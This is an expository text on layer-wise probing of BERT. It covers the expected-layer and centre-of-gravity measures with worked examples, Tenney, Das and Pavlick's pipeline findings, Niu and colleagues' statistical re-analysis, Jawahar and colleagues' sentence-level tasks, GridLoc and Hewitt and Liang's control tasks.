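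### Averaging the gains

The expected layer is the average layer number weighted by the differential scores:

$$\bar{E}_\Delta[\ell] = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell \cdot \Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta^{(\ell)}}$$

Suppose the cumulative probes for a four-layer network score 80, 88, 92, 95 and 94.

| Layer $\ell$ | Score | $\Delta^{(\ell)}$ | $\ell \cdot \Delta^{(\ell)}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
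| 0 | 80 | | |
| 1 | 88 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 92 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 95 | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 94 | −1 | −4 |
| Sum | | 14 | 21 |

The expected layer is 21/14 = 1.5.

The formula would be much less useful with single-layer probes. Suppose that a probe on layer 4 alone scored only 90 because the layer had discarded some information, and that the other scores stayed the same. The last difference would be −5, and the expected layer would be 5/10 = 0.5, which is below layer 1, the first layer that can contribute a gain.

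The formula leaves out layer 0 because Tenney, Das and Pavlick wanted to measure what the contextual layers do, and at layer 0 the probe can solve the examples from the words alone. If the 80 points at layer 0 counted as a gain at position 0, the expected layer would be 21/94 = 0.22. It would then depend mostly on how easy the labels are to guess from the words, and much less on where context helps.

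They also leave out the 6 points between the final score of 94 and a perfect 100. No layer solved these examples, so they have no layer number. Placing them at an imaginary layer 5 would raise the result to 51/20 = 2.55, and layer 10 would raise it to 81/20 = 4.05.

Because of these two omissions, the expected layer covers only the 14 points between the lexical baseline and the full probe. Another task might gain only 2 points from context, and its expected layer would look just as precise. An expected layer should therefore appear with the baseline and full scores, which Tenney, Das and Pavlick do report.

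### Why it is a pseudo-expectation

If the probes continue to classify an example correctly at every layer after they first do so, the formula gives the average layer at which examples became correct, excluding those already correct at layer 0. Suppose accuracy on 100 examples is 80%, 88%, 92%, 95% and 95% at layers 0 to 4. Eight examples then became correct at layer 1, four at layer 2 and three at layer 3. The formula gives 25/15 = 1.67, which is the average layer for those 15 examples.

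Tenney, Das and Pavlick call their version a pseudo-expectation because F1 is not an average over examples. Suppose there are 100 true labels and a probe makes 100 positive predictions, 60 of them correct, for an F1 of 60. If another layer removes 20 of the wrong predictions, F1 rises to 66.7, although no additional true labels have been identified. The differential score for that layer therefore does not correspond to any number of newly labelled spans.

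*Derivational Probing* avoids this problem because its score is the share of grammatical links that the probe recovers. Even with such a score, each difference is a net change, so a layer gets zero weight if five examples become correct there and five others become wrong.

The formula can also give the wrong average when a score falls. If the last score in the ideal case drops from 95 to 94, one example has become wrong at layer 4, and the average for the examples that remain correct depends on which one it was. If that example was solved at layer 1, the average for the other 14 is 24/14 = 1.71. If it was solved at layer 3, the average is 22/14 = 1.57. The formula gives 1.5 in both cases because it subtracts an example solved at layer 4, although no example was solved there.

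### An equivalent formula

A second form of the expected layer makes its weaknesses easier to see. Write $S(\ell)$ for the score of $P^{(\ell)}$. In the sum of the differences, every intermediate score appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so only the total gain remains:

$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta^{(\ell)} = S(L) - S(0)$$

In the numerator, $S(\ell)$ appears $\ell$ times with a plus and $\ell + 1$ times with a minus, except for the top score, which appears $L$ times with a plus:

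$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell\,\big(S(\ell) - S(\ell-1)\big) = L\,S(L) - \sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1} S(\ell) = L\,\big(S(L) - S(0)\big) - \sum_{\ell=1}^{L-1} \big(S(\ell) - S(0)\big)$$

The last step measures every score from the baseline, which removes the term for layer 0. Dividing by the total gain gives

$$\bar{E}_\Delta[\ell] = L - \sum_{\ell=1}^{L-1} \frac{S(\ell) - S(0)}{S(L) - S(0)}$$

Each fraction is the share of the total gain that the probe has reached by layer $\ell$. In the worked example, the shares at layers 1 to 3 are 8/14, 12/14 and 15/14. They sum to 2.5, so the expected layer is 4 − 2.5 = 1.5, as before. The sooner the scores rise, the larger the shares and the lower the expected layer.

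The expected layer depends on the intermediate scores only through their sum, so their order makes no difference. If the scores were 80, 95, 88, 92 and 94, the expected layer would still be 1.5, although the best score would now come at layer 1. Steadily rising scores can have only one order, but when scores don't rise steadily, an early peak and a late one can give the same expected layer.

### Small total gains

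The total gain is the denominator of every share, so the expected layer becomes unstable when the gain is small. An error of one point in an intermediate score shifts the expected layer by 1/G layers, where G is the total gain in points. That is 0.07 layers for a gain of 14 points, but a whole layer for a gain of one point.

Errors in the top score usually matter more, because that score affects every share. The table shows the effect of changing the top score by one point, with all other scores unchanged, for two tasks in a 24-layer network that both start with an expected layer of 4.

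| Total gain | Top score one point lower | Original value | Top score one point higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 2.6 | 4 | 5.25 |
| 3 points | −6 | 4 | 9 |

Errors of this size are realistic. BERT-large gained only 6.2 points on SPR1, a task that Tenney, Das and Pavlick also used, and Tenney and colleagues gave the model's score on it a confidence interval of about ±1.

*Derivational Probing* reports expected layers averaged over five random seeds, with standard deviations. The standard deviations measure how much the expected layer varies with randomness in training the probe, but not how much it would vary with a different sample of test sentences.

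### Falling scores

If the score rises at least once and never falls, the expected layer lies between 1 and $L$, because it is an ordinary weighted average of the layer numbers. Negative differences can put it outside this range. For example, if a four-layer network scores 80, 85, 85, 85 and 81, the differences are 5, 0, 0 and −4, and the expected layer is (5 − 16)/1 = −11, even though the only gain was at layer 1.

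The next table keeps the first four scores at 80, 85, 85 and 85 and changes only the last.

| Score at layer 4 | Total gain | Expected layer |
|---|---|---|
| 85 | 5 | 1 |
| 84 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 83 | 3 | −1 |
| 82 | 2 | −3.5 |
| 81 | 1 | −11 |
| 80 | 0 | undefined |
| 79 | −1 | 19 |

Smaller distortions are harder to notice than a value that falls outside the network. In the first worked example, the drop from 95 to 94 lowered the expected layer from 1.67 to 1.5, which looks like an ordinary result. In general, a drop at a layer above the expected layer lowers it, and a drop at a layer below raises it, as long as the total gain stays positive.

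Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, set negative differences to zero. They then divide each remaining gain by the total, so the shares are never negative and add up to one. This rule puts the entire gain at layer 1 for the scores that gave −11.

Setting drops to zero can distort the expected layer when scores fluctuate by chance. Suppose a five-layer network scores 80, 85, 84, 85, 84 and 85 at layers 0 to 5. The only lasting improvement is at layer 1. Setting the two drops to zero leaves gains of 5, 1 and 1 at layers 1, 3 and 5, so the expected layer is 13/7 = 1.86. The unmodified formula gives 7/5 = 1.4, which is closer to 1, because the drops partly cancel the recoveries that follow them.

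Kunz and Kuhlmann's main measure compares a probe on layers $\ell - 1$ and $\ell$, joined end to end, with a probe on layer $\ell - 1$ alone. Because the joined input includes layer $\ell - 1$, information that layer $\ell$ has discarded doesn't count as a loss. Unlike a cumulative probe, the joined probe has no direct access to the layers below $\ell - 1$. In their experiments, subtracting each layer's single-layer probe score from the next layer's gave almost the same results.

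In their results, the best layer and the layer with the largest gain can be far apart. In one task, the probe had to predict the position of the word on which a given word grammatically depends. Across seven 12-layer BERT models, each for a different language, the best single layer was 6.1 on average, while the largest gain came at layer 2.1. The middle layers scored highest, but most of the improvement came in earlier layers.

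### Different profiles with the same average

Even when every difference is positive, a single average can hide where the gains are. Two five-layer networks illustrate this:

| Scores for layers 0 to 5 | Gains | Expected layer |
|---|---|---|
| 80, 85, 85, 85, 85, 90 | 5 at layer 1, 5 at layer 5 | (5 + 25)/10 = 3 |
| 80, 80, 80, 90, 90, 90 | 10 at layer 3 | 30/10 = 3 |

Layer 3 contributes the entire improvement in one network and nothing in the other.

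Small gains at late layers can also reverse the order of two tasks. Suppose that in a 24-layer network one task makes 90% of its gain at layer 1 and 10% at layer 24, while another makes its entire gain at layer 3. The first task has an expected layer of 3.3 and the second has an expected layer of 3, so the first ranks as later even though it is mostly complete at layer 1. The step from layer 1 to layer 2 also counts the same in the average as the step from layer 20 to layer 21, although layer numbers strictly provide only an order.

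The expected layer and the centre of gravity can differ widely because the expected layer averages the layers by how much each adds to the probe's score, while the centre of gravity averages them by the weight the full probe gives each. If 90% of the gain comes at layer 3 and 10% at layer 15, the expected layer is 4.2. The full probe may still put nearly all its weight on layer 15, because that layer can contain the information from layer 3 as well as the late addition. The centre of gravity would then be close to 15. Both values would be correct, since most of the improvement comes early but layer 15 is the best place to read the result.

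### Measuring concentration

To measure how evenly a profile is spread over the layers, Tenney, Das and Pavlick compute its Kullback–Leibler divergence from a uniform distribution. For shares $p_1, \ldots, p_n$ that are not negative and sum to one, this is

$$K(p) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} p_j \ln \frac{p_j}{1/n} = \ln n - H(p), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} p_j \ln p_j$$

where $H$ is the entropy and a share of zero contributes nothing. $K$ is zero when all layers have equal shares and reaches its maximum, $\ln n$, when one layer has everything. For the 25 mixing weights of BERT-large, the maximum is about 3.22.

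This measure distinguishes the two networks that have an expected layer of 3. The network with its whole gain at layer 3 has $K = \ln 5 \approx 1.61$, and the one with equal gains at layers 1 and 5 has $K = \ln 5 - \ln 2 \approx 0.92$. But $K$ does not depend on the distance between layers, so equal gains at layers 3 and 4 would also give 0.92. The standard deviation would distinguish these two cases, since it is 2 layers for gains at layers 1 and 5 and 0.5 layers for gains at layers 3 and 4.

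$K$ is always defined for mixing weights because the softmax produces only positive numbers. Differential scores can be negative, which can leave $K$ undefined. For example, dividing the differences 8, 4, 3 and −1 by their sum gives 0.57, 0.29, 0.21 and −0.07. These add up to 1, but they are not a probability distribution, and −0.07 has no real logarithm.

Tenney, Das and Pavlick report $K$ for the differential scores without stating how they treated negative values, and the choice can change the result considerably. Setting the −1 to zero and dividing again gives $K \approx 0.38$. Using its absolute value gives 0.21, because the drop then counts as a gain at layer 4. When a profile contains drops, $K$ measures the concentration of an altered profile, so its values can be compared between tasks only if the researcher altered all the profiles in the same way.

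The following table lists each measure with its data and the question it answers.

| Measure | Computed from | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar mixing weights | The training data, through one probe with access to all layers | In what proportions does the probe combine the layers? |
| Centre of gravity | The mixing weights of layers 0 to $L$ | Where is the average position of those weights? |
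| Cumulative score | Held-out examples, with one probe for each value of $\ell$ | How well can a probe predict the label from layers 0 to $\ell$? |
| Differential score | Two neighbouring cumulative scores | How much does layer $\ell$ add to what the layers below provide? |
| Expected layer | The differential scores of layers 1 to $L$ | Where, on average, does the improvement over the lexical baseline occur? |
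| Divergence from uniform | The mixing weights, or the differential scores if none is negative | Do a few layers account for most of the profile, or do many contribute? |

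## The 2019 study of BERT and its statistical re-analysis

Tenney, Das and Pavlick calculated the expected layer and the centre of gravity for both original versions of BERT, using the variants that convert all text to lower case. Google had trained these models on 3.3 billion words of English. The study covers the eight edge-probing tasks, using OntoNotes for coreference and SPR1 for proto-roles. Most of its results are for the 24-layer BERT-large. In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) tested the published numbers statistically and called the evidence for a pipeline inconclusive.

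### The order of the tasks in BERT-large

| Task | Expected layer | Centre of gravity |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 3.39 | 11.68 |
| Constituents | 3.79 | 13.06 |
| Dependencies | 5.69 | 13.75 |
| Entities | 4.64 | 13.16 |
| Semantic roles | 6.54 | 13.63 |
| Coreference | 9.47 | 15.80 |
| Proto-roles | 9.93 | 12.72 |
| Relation classification | 9.40 | 12.83 |

According to Tenney, Das and Pavlick, BERT processes parts of speech first, followed by constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. The five tasks' expected layers rise in that order, which has a 1 in 120 probability of happening by chance.

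The other three tasks fit less well. The paper's abstract places entities after parsing, but their expected layer falls between those of the two parsing tasks, constituents and dependencies. Proto-roles overlap with semantic roles, but their expected layer is 3.4 layers higher than that of semantic roles and is the highest of all the tasks. Relation classification and coreference have almost the same expected layer.

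Some of these departures may be noise, because the expected layer is unstable when context adds little to the score. In the earlier edge-probing study, context improved BERT-large's entity score by only 4.7 points. A half-point error in the top score would then move the expected layer for entities to 2.3, before both parsing tasks, or to 6.5, after both. For proto-roles, which gained 6.2 points, a one-point error would give 7.2 or 11.9. Relation classification gained 26.2 points, so a one-point error would move its expected layer by less than 0.6. The paper gives each value without an error range.

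The centres of gravity separate the tasks much less. Parts of speech have the lowest value and coreference the highest, as the pipeline would predict. The other six tasks lie between 12.72 and 13.75. Semantic roles are slightly below dependencies, and proto-roles and relation classification are below constituents. The centres of gravity clearly follow the trend only for parts of speech and coreference, although Tenney, Das and Pavlick describe it as consistent across both measures.

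### Early gains and late weights

In BERT-large, the differential scores for many tasks are highest in layers 1 to 7, while the mixing weights concentrate in layers 9 to 20. The average layer computed from the scores and the one computed from the weights are 9.3 layers apart for constituents and 2.8 for proto-roles.

Tenney, Das and Pavlick attribute the early gains to shortcuts. Many labels are easy to guess from shallow statistics, such as which words appear next to each other, and a single layer of attention is enough to bring in information from a neighbouring word. Harder examples may not be classified correctly until much later layers. The full probe uses a single set of weights for easy and hard examples, so it favours the higher layers, which contain information added by both early and late layers. In line with this explanation, the paper reports that when the weights are highly concentrated,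 the largest ones fall on or just after the last layers that still improve the score.

If shortcuts explain the early gains, the gains on harder examples should come later. Kunz and Kuhlmann tested a version of this prediction on part-of-speech tags. They scored words with their usual tag separately from words with an unusual one, since a probe cannot get the unusual tags right by memorising the most common tag for each word. Averaged across seven 12-layer BERT models, the best single layer was later for the unusual tags, as predicted (6.1 compared with 3.6). But the largest gain over the previous layer came earlier for the unusual tags, at layer 1.3 compared with 2.1. The first three layers provided about 76% of the total gain for both groups.

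The early layers therefore help with harder cases too, at least for parts of speech. Identifying an unusual tag requires context, though the previous word may be enough. The result is weaker evidence about coreference, where the decisive word can be many tokens away.

### The 12-layer model

Tenney, Das and Pavlick found the same general order in BERT-base. They described a stretching effect, in which the representations for a task concentrate at about the same relative depth in both models. For example, a task centred on layer 16 of the 24-layer model would be centred on about layer 8 of the 12-layer model.

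The stretching suggests that training spreads the work over however many layers are available, since a task that needed a fixed number of processing steps would occupy the same layer numbers in both networks. A layer number from one model therefore does not apply to a model of a different depth. Even relative depths need care when applied to other models, because these two share their training text and objective.

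### Two sentences traced through the layers

Averages over thousands of examples do not show whether BERT handles each sentence in the same order. To look at single sentences, Tenney, Das and Pavlick used the OntoNotes development set, which has labels for parts of speech, constituents, entities, semantic roles and coreference on the same text. They collected the predictions of the cumulative probes for BERT-base and followed the probability of each label from layer to layer. Most words are uninteresting here (a probe tags "the" correctly almost everywhere), so they searched for ambiguous sentences and selected examples from those.

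One example sentence begins "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits", where "smoked" means "beat badly" and "toronto" is a sports team. With only the lowest layers, the entity probe labels "toronto" as a geopolitical entity, the OntoNotes category for cities and countries. The role probe settles on ARG1, the participant that undergoes the event, by layer 2 or 3. Tenney, Das and Pavlick's conference poster shows the entity probe's label changing from place to organisation between layers 3 and 7. On average, BERT resolves entities before semantic roles, but in this sentence the role comes first. Tenney and colleagues interpret this as BERT using the role to revise the entity type, because a team is more likely than a city to be "smoked" in the playoffs.

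The other example begins "china today blacked out a cnn interview". "China Today" is the name of a television network, but in lower case the words could also mean that China did something today. At first the probes label "today" as a common noun, a date and a marker of when the event took place. The part-of-speech probe switches to proper noun in layers 3 to 5, and the entity probe switches from date to organisation in layers 4 to 5. From layers 6 to 9 the role probe begins to give some probability to ARG0, the participant who acts. These revisions follow the usual order, but each replaces an earlier answer, which a conventional pipeline could not do.

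The traces are weaker evidence about how one decision affects another. Each layer's prediction comes from a separately trained probe, so the sequence is not a record of decisions inside BERT. In the Toronto sentence, the word "playoffs" could have changed the entity type directly rather than through the semantic role. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher would have to remove the role information and check whether the entity type still changed. According to the abstract, the model "can and often does" adjust the pipeline in this way. The examples support "can", but the paper has no count of such sentences to support "often".

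Niu and colleagues also question the use of the strict pipeline as the standard of comparison. The pioneers of machine translation processed words, grammar and meaning in separate stages, but they tried to carry ambiguities forward from each stage instead of resolving them immediately. The strict pipeline dates from the late 1970s and early 1980s, and researchers almost immediately described it as a convenient abstraction. If BERT revises its early interpretations, it is closer to the older, more flexible approach than to the strict pipeline.

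### Correlation with the pipeline order

Tenney, Das and Pavlick judged the order by looking at the values. Niu and colleagues instead ranked the tasks from 1 to 8 in the order of the table above and computed Pearson's correlation between the ranks and each measure. This correlation is 1 if the values rise along a straight line, −1 if they fall along one, and near 0 if there is no linear trend.

| Measure for each task | Correlation with pipeline order | p-value |
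|---|---|---|
| Expected layer | 0.933 | 0.0005 |
| Centre of gravity | 0.319 | 0.44 |
| Concentration of the differential scores | −0.869 | 0.005 |

The expected layer follows the pipeline order closely, but the centre of gravity correlates with it so weakly that eight unrelated values would often produce a similar correlation by chance. These are Pearson correlations, which treat the ranks as evenly spaced. Spearman's correlation, which uses only the order of the values, is similar, at 0.90 for the expected layer and 0.10 for the centre of gravity.

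Most of the disagreement comes from two tasks, proto-roles and relation classification, for which Tenney, Das and Pavlick found nearly uniform mixing weights. The centres of gravity for these tasks, 12.72 and 12.83, are therefore close to the midpoint of 12 and don't show that BERT handles the tasks early. For the five tasks that the paper lists as a progression, the correlation between the centre of gravity and the order is 0.94.

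Including all the tasks and leaving some out are both open to criticism. Traditional systems had no stage for proto-roles, so their rank of 7 is fairly arbitrary. But the authors stated their five-task progression after seeing the results, and any order looks better without the tasks that fit it worst. The objection succeeds against the claim that both measures show the same trend across the suite, but it doesn't show that the mixing weights contradict the order.

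### Late or spread out

The third row of the table is more damaging. Concentration is the divergence of a task's differential scores from a uniform profile, and it falls along the pipeline almost as regularly as the expected layer rises. Eight tasks are too few to tell which relationship is stronger. If the tasks were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the expected layer's correlation of 0.933 would run from about 0.67 to 0.99, which includes the 0.869 for concentration. The order may therefore show that BERT processes meaning later than grammar, or only that it spreads the processing of meaning more evenly across layers.

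The second possibility can easily look like the first. If a task's gains were the same at all 24 layers, its expected layer would be 12.5. If a task instead made 79% of its gain at layer 1 and spread the rest evenly across all 24 layers, its expected layer would be 3.4, the value for parts of speech. Changing the 79% to 52% gives 6.5, the value for semantic roles, and changing it to 26% gives 9.5, the value for coreference. All three tasks would gain more at layer 1 than at any other layer, and no layer would specialise in coreference, but their expected layers would form the reported sequence.

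Niu and colleagues point out that in the real profiles, as in these invented ones, the largest gains come early. All eight tasks have their largest gain in the first four layers, and six have it at layer 1. They consider the data equally consistent with a model in which surface, syntactic and semantic information run in parallel through all the layers, with semantic information spread more evenly. They also report that harder tasks are more spread out across the layers, with a correlation of 0.879 in absolute value, so the sequence of tasks could partly reflect their difficulty.

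Tenney, Das and Pavlick had described the spread themselves. They report that syntactic information is easier to localise, while semantic information is generally distributed across the network. For relations and proto-roles, the examples that need context become solvable gradually over nearly all the layers. Entities show a large gain at layer 1 and then many small gains in later layers, perhaps because the higher layers help with fine distinctions, such as whether a name refers to an organisation or a place. They left open whether BERT has trouble representing the right abstraction or whether meaning is inherently harder to localise.

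The abstract of "BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline" is less cautious and refers to "regions responsible for each step". The paper's own results rule out that description for proto-roles and relations. Niu and colleagues go too far, however, when they also count coreference among the tasks that cannot be localised. Coreference has a centre of gravity of 15.80, nearly four layers above the value for uniform weights, so the full probe clearly puts more weight on the upper half of the network. Coreference is therefore the study's best candidate for a late task, although its largest single gain comes at an early layer.

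### Whether layer numbers can be averaged

Niu and colleagues object to the expected layer itself. They argue that layer numbers are ordinal data, like places in a race. On this view, layer 20 comes after layer 10, but we can't assume that the distance between them is twice the distance between layers 10 and 15. Multiplying gains by layer numbers and adding up the products would therefore be a statistical fallacy.

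It is reasonable to treat the steps between layers as equal, because a layer number counts the blocks that a vector has passed through, and BERT's blocks all have the same design and size. An average of these counts is meaningful, just as one can average the number of attempts people need to pass a test even if the attempts differ in difficulty. The expected layer can therefore describe how many blocks of computation precede a typical gain, but not how much linguistic processing does, because two blocks of the same size may change the vectors by very different amounts.

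Even without equal steps, an order between two tasks can be secure. Write $F(\ell)$ for the share of a task's total gain that the cumulative probe has reached by layer $\ell$, and replace the layer numbers with any increasing scale $g(\ell)$. The average position of the gains is then

$$g(L) - \sum_{\ell=1}^{L-1} F(\ell)\,\big(g(\ell+1) - g(\ell)\big)$$

With $g(\ell) = \ell$, this is the ordinary expected layer. The steps of $g$ can be any size but are always positive, so if one task's $F(\ell)$ is higher than another's at every layer below the top, it has the lower average on every possible scale. If the two curves cross, the order depends on the scale.

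This happens with the two tasks compared earlier, one with 90% of its gain at layer 1 and 10% at layer 24, the other with its whole gain at layer 3. The first ranks later on the ordinary scale, but on a logarithmic scale, where higher layers lie closer together, the averages are 0.32 and 1.10, and the order reverses. The ordinal objection is decisive here. It fails for the invented profiles with some gain at layer 1 and the rest spread evenly, because their curves never cross and their order is therefore the same on any scale that keeps the layers in sequence. Those tasks still don't occupy separate regions of layers, so the objection about spread is independent of the one about layer numbers.

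Neither study compares the curves of the eight tasks in this way. Niu and colleagues used Kendall's coefficient to measure how regularly the gains decline with depth. The coefficient is the share of layer pairs in which the lower layer has the larger gain, minus the share in which the higher layer does.

| Task | Kendall's coefficient | Pairs in which the lower layer gains more |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0.659 | 83% |
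| Constituents | 0.413 | 71% |
| Dependencies | 0.493 | 75% |
| Entities | 0.377 | 69% |
| Semantic roles | 0.333 | 67% |
| Coreference | 0.428 | 71% |
| Proto-roles | 0.370 | 69% |
| Relation classification | 0.261 | 63% |

The coefficient is positive for every task, so the gains tend to decline with depth even for the supposedly late tasks. Coreference has a slightly higher coefficient than constituents, which reverses their order. The correlation with the pipeline is −0.793, which is strong but weaker than the correlation for concentration.

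This alternative avoids assumptions about the distance between layers, but it does so by ignoring the size of the gains, so a difference of 0.01 points between two upper layers counts as much as a difference of five points between two lower ones. Niu and colleagues also had to read the ranks from bar charts without labelled values. The reversal of coreference and constituents rests on a difference of 0.015 and deserves little weight.

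### Ten sentence-level tasks

Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019) made a similar claim about BERT in the same year, based on different experiments. *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?* concluded that BERT captures surface information in its lower layers, syntax in the middle and meaning at the top. They trained a separate classifier on each layer of BERT-base, without mixing layers. In most of their experiments, the classifier received only the vector for a special marker at the start of the input and had to predict a property of the whole sentence.

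| Category | What the classifier predicts | Best layer | Accuracy there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | Length of the sentence | 3 | 96.2% |
| Surface | Which word from a fixed list it contains | 4 | 69.8% |
| Syntactic | Depth of the syntax tree | 6 | 41.3% |
| Syntactic | Sequence of phrases at the top of the tree | 7 | 84.1% |
| Syntactic | Whether two neighbouring words have changed places | 9 | 87.0% |
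| Semantic | Tense of the main verb | 9 | 90.0% |
| Semantic | Singular or plural subject | 6 | 88.1% |
| Semantic | Singular or plural object | 7 | 82.2% |
| Semantic | Whether a random noun or verb has replaced the original | 12 | 65.2% |
| Semantic | Whether two joined clauses have changed places | 9 | 78.7% |

The surface tasks show a different pattern from the others. For example, accuracy on sentence length falls from 96.2% at layer 3 to 69.5% at layer 12. The top layer of a copy of BERT with random weights scores about 21 points higher than the trained top layer, so training makes the upper layers worse at preserving sentence length. Jawahar and colleagues suggest that training weakens such simple features to make room for more complex information.

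Syntax and meaning are much harder to tell apart. The syntactic tasks peak at layers 6, 7 and 9, as do four of the five semantic tasks. For tense, it hardly matters which layer is best, because accuracy stays between 89.5% and 90.0% from layer 5 to the top. Niu and colleagues also agree with one of their reviewers that tense and number, which are labelled semantic, arguably belong to grammar.

Niu and colleagues tested the three-level order by ranking the surface tasks 1, the syntactic tasks 2 and the semantic tasks 3. Kendall's coefficient between these ranks and the tasks' best layers was 0.596, but fell to 0.269 without the two surface tasks. They also assigned each task a layer of its own, choosing the combination with the highest overall accuracy. The coefficient was then 0.455 with the surface tasks and 0.049 without them. These scores support a difference between the surface tasks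 and the others, but not a syntactic level below a semantic one.

The structure of whole sentences is easiest to read in the middle layers, but other results from Jawahar and colleagues show that the type of a short phrase is most visible near the bottom of the network. They took 3,000 labelled phrases, built a vector for each from its first and last tokens, and grouped the vectors into ten clusters without using the labels. The clusters matched the phrase types best at layer 1, with a normalised mutual information (a measure of agreement from 0 to 1) of 0.38. From layer 6 on, the value was 0.20 or less.

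They also tried to reconstruct BERT's sentence vectors from the individual words, each combined with a marker for its place in the sentence. In layers 1 to 4, numbering the words from left to right fitted as well as marking their positions in the syntax tree, or slightly better. From layer 5 on, the tree positions gave the smallest error. This is some evidence that tree structure becomes more important after the first few layers, and unlike most probing results, it does not depend on a classifier trained to predict linguistic labels.

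The layer at which a model does best on a task can also depend on the distance between the relevant words. In a test of whether a masked verb should be singular or plural, Jawahar and colleagues counted the nouns of the opposite number between the subject and the verb, such as "cabinet" in "the keys to the cabinet are". Layer 8 gave the best results with up to two such nouns, and layer 9 with three or four. With one such noun, accuracy rose from 40.4% at layer 1 to 75.7% at layer 8, while with none it rose only from 90.9% to 95.7%. The grammatical rule is the same in every case, so a higher level of language cannot explain the later gains. Coreference usually links words that are further apart than those in a dependency, so distance may explain part of its high expected layer.

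### GridLoc

Niu and colleagues then built their own probe, GridLoc, to measure things a single average leaves out. Unlike the scalar mix, GridLoc computes new layer weights for each sentence. At each layer, a recurrent network processes all the token vectors and assigns each token a weight, and the weighted sum gives one vector for that layer. The probe then weights the layers in the same way and passes the combined vector to a classifier. The two sets of weights form a grid that shows which tokens and layers the probe weights most heavily.

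They trained GridLoc on BERT-base with the ten sentence-level tasks of Jawahar and colleagues rather than the eight edge-probing tasks. They repeated each experiment with 20 random seeds and recorded the weights at each of the 30 passes through the training data, which gave 600 measurements per task. The correlation between the favoured layer and the three-level order was 0.503 with all the tasks and 0.134 without the surface tasks. This result agrees with their re-analysis of the single-layer scores and uses far more measurements, but it still covers only the same ten tasks.

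The favoured layer also varied from sentence to sentence. Its standard deviation ranged from 0.6 layers for tree depth to 2.4 for tense, in a 12-layer network. For the task with swapped neighbouring words, the standard deviation was 2.16 with one random seed and 0.78 with another. In one run of the replaced-word task, the average weights did not settle until about the fifteenth pass through the data. A single training run is therefore poor evidence of small differences between layers, and several centres of gravity in the 2019 study are only a few tenths of a layer apart.

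The choice of token was much more stable. In nine of the ten tasks, the probe usually favoured the same token at every layer, and the choice made linguistic sense, such as the verb for tense, the subject noun for subject number, and the conjunction for swapped clauses. The exception was tree depth, for which the probe selected different parts of speech at different layers. Prepositions received the most weight at layer 3.2 on average, verbs at 5.0 and nouns at 7.3.

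Niu and colleagues take this as evidence against a pipeline, since all parts of speech belong to the same level of analysis and should occupy the same layers. This inference is doubtful because the weights show where a probe for tree depth finds each kind of word useful, which need not be where BERT encodes the word's part of speech. English has few prepositions, and a probe can recognise most of them from word identity, which is easy to recover in the lower layers. Niu and colleagues also find it unclear how the pattern relates to tree depth.

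GridLoc has limits as a test of the 2019 order. Its layer weights, like the centre of gravity, show which layers a trained classifier uses most, and the centre of gravity already ordered the tasks only weakly. The weights do not show where the scores improve, which is the basis of the expected layer. GridLoc's recurrent network also reads the whole sentence and can learn to combine words itself, which edge probing was designed to prevent. Niu and colleagues argue that attention weights avoid overfitting because they are not the training target. But the probe learns these weights from the same labelled data as its other parameters, and their own results show how much the weights depend on the random seed. GridLoc therefore undermines the division between syntax and meaning in Jawahar and colleagues' tasks more than it undermines the expected layers.

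### Falling scores and the limits stated in 2019

Niu and colleagues also consider probe performance an unreliable measure of knowledge. The cumulative scores would never fall if they reflected only the information available, but the charts in the 2019 paper contain many drops. If overfitting causes the drops, as Tenney, Das and Pavlick suggest, a score depends on both what the layers contain and how well the probe generalises. Niu and colleagues argue that these factors are hard to separate.

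This objection rules out reading a differential score as an amount of information. It is weaker against using the expected layer to measure how easily a probe can extract a label, because ease of extraction includes the probe's ability to generalise. Niu and colleagues also describe the differential scores as learned rather than as actual changes in F1, which contradicts the definition in the 2019 paper. A more practical remedy would be to repeat the cumulative probes with several random seeds and test samples, to see which drops and which differences between expected layers are larger than the noise.

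Tenney, Das and Pavlick had called their work exploratory. They noted that it covered only one kind of encoder and that further research was needed to establish whether the trends hold in general. They also warned that a pattern may exist even if the probe doesn't find it, and that finding a pattern doesn't show how the model uses it, so they recommended combining probes with studies of the model's behaviour.

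## Controls on the probe and its data

A probe with enough parameters can learn part of a task by itself, and it can get some test examples right only because it saw the same words in training. The probe scores in the 2019 layer profiles may therefore partly reflect the probe and its training data rather than BERT. If these effects were equally strong at every layer, they would raise all the scores without changing the order of the tasks. But they could distort the order if their strength varied between layers, for example because individual words are easier to recognise from the lower layers than from the upper ones.

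### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained a probe on random labels to measure how much it can learn by itself. For parts of speech, they drew one of 45 tags at random for each word in the vocabulary, in roughly the same proportions as the real tags. Each word kept its tag everywhere, so if "dog" was assigned "adverb", every "dog" in the training and test data was labelled an adverb. Knowing grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. At best, it can get every word right that occurred in training and guess the rest.

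Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

$$\text{selectivity} = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{linguistic}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{control}}$$

The table shows the results for three probes on ELMo's first contextual layer.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer with 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer with 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

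All three probes tag about equally well, but the one with 1,000 hidden units also learns nearly all the random tags. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Training on fewer sentences and penalising large weights also made probes more selective. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and is the most common way to restrain a probe, did not reliably help. Hewitt and Liang consider probes with hundreds of hidden units larger than necessary, and the edge probe has 256.

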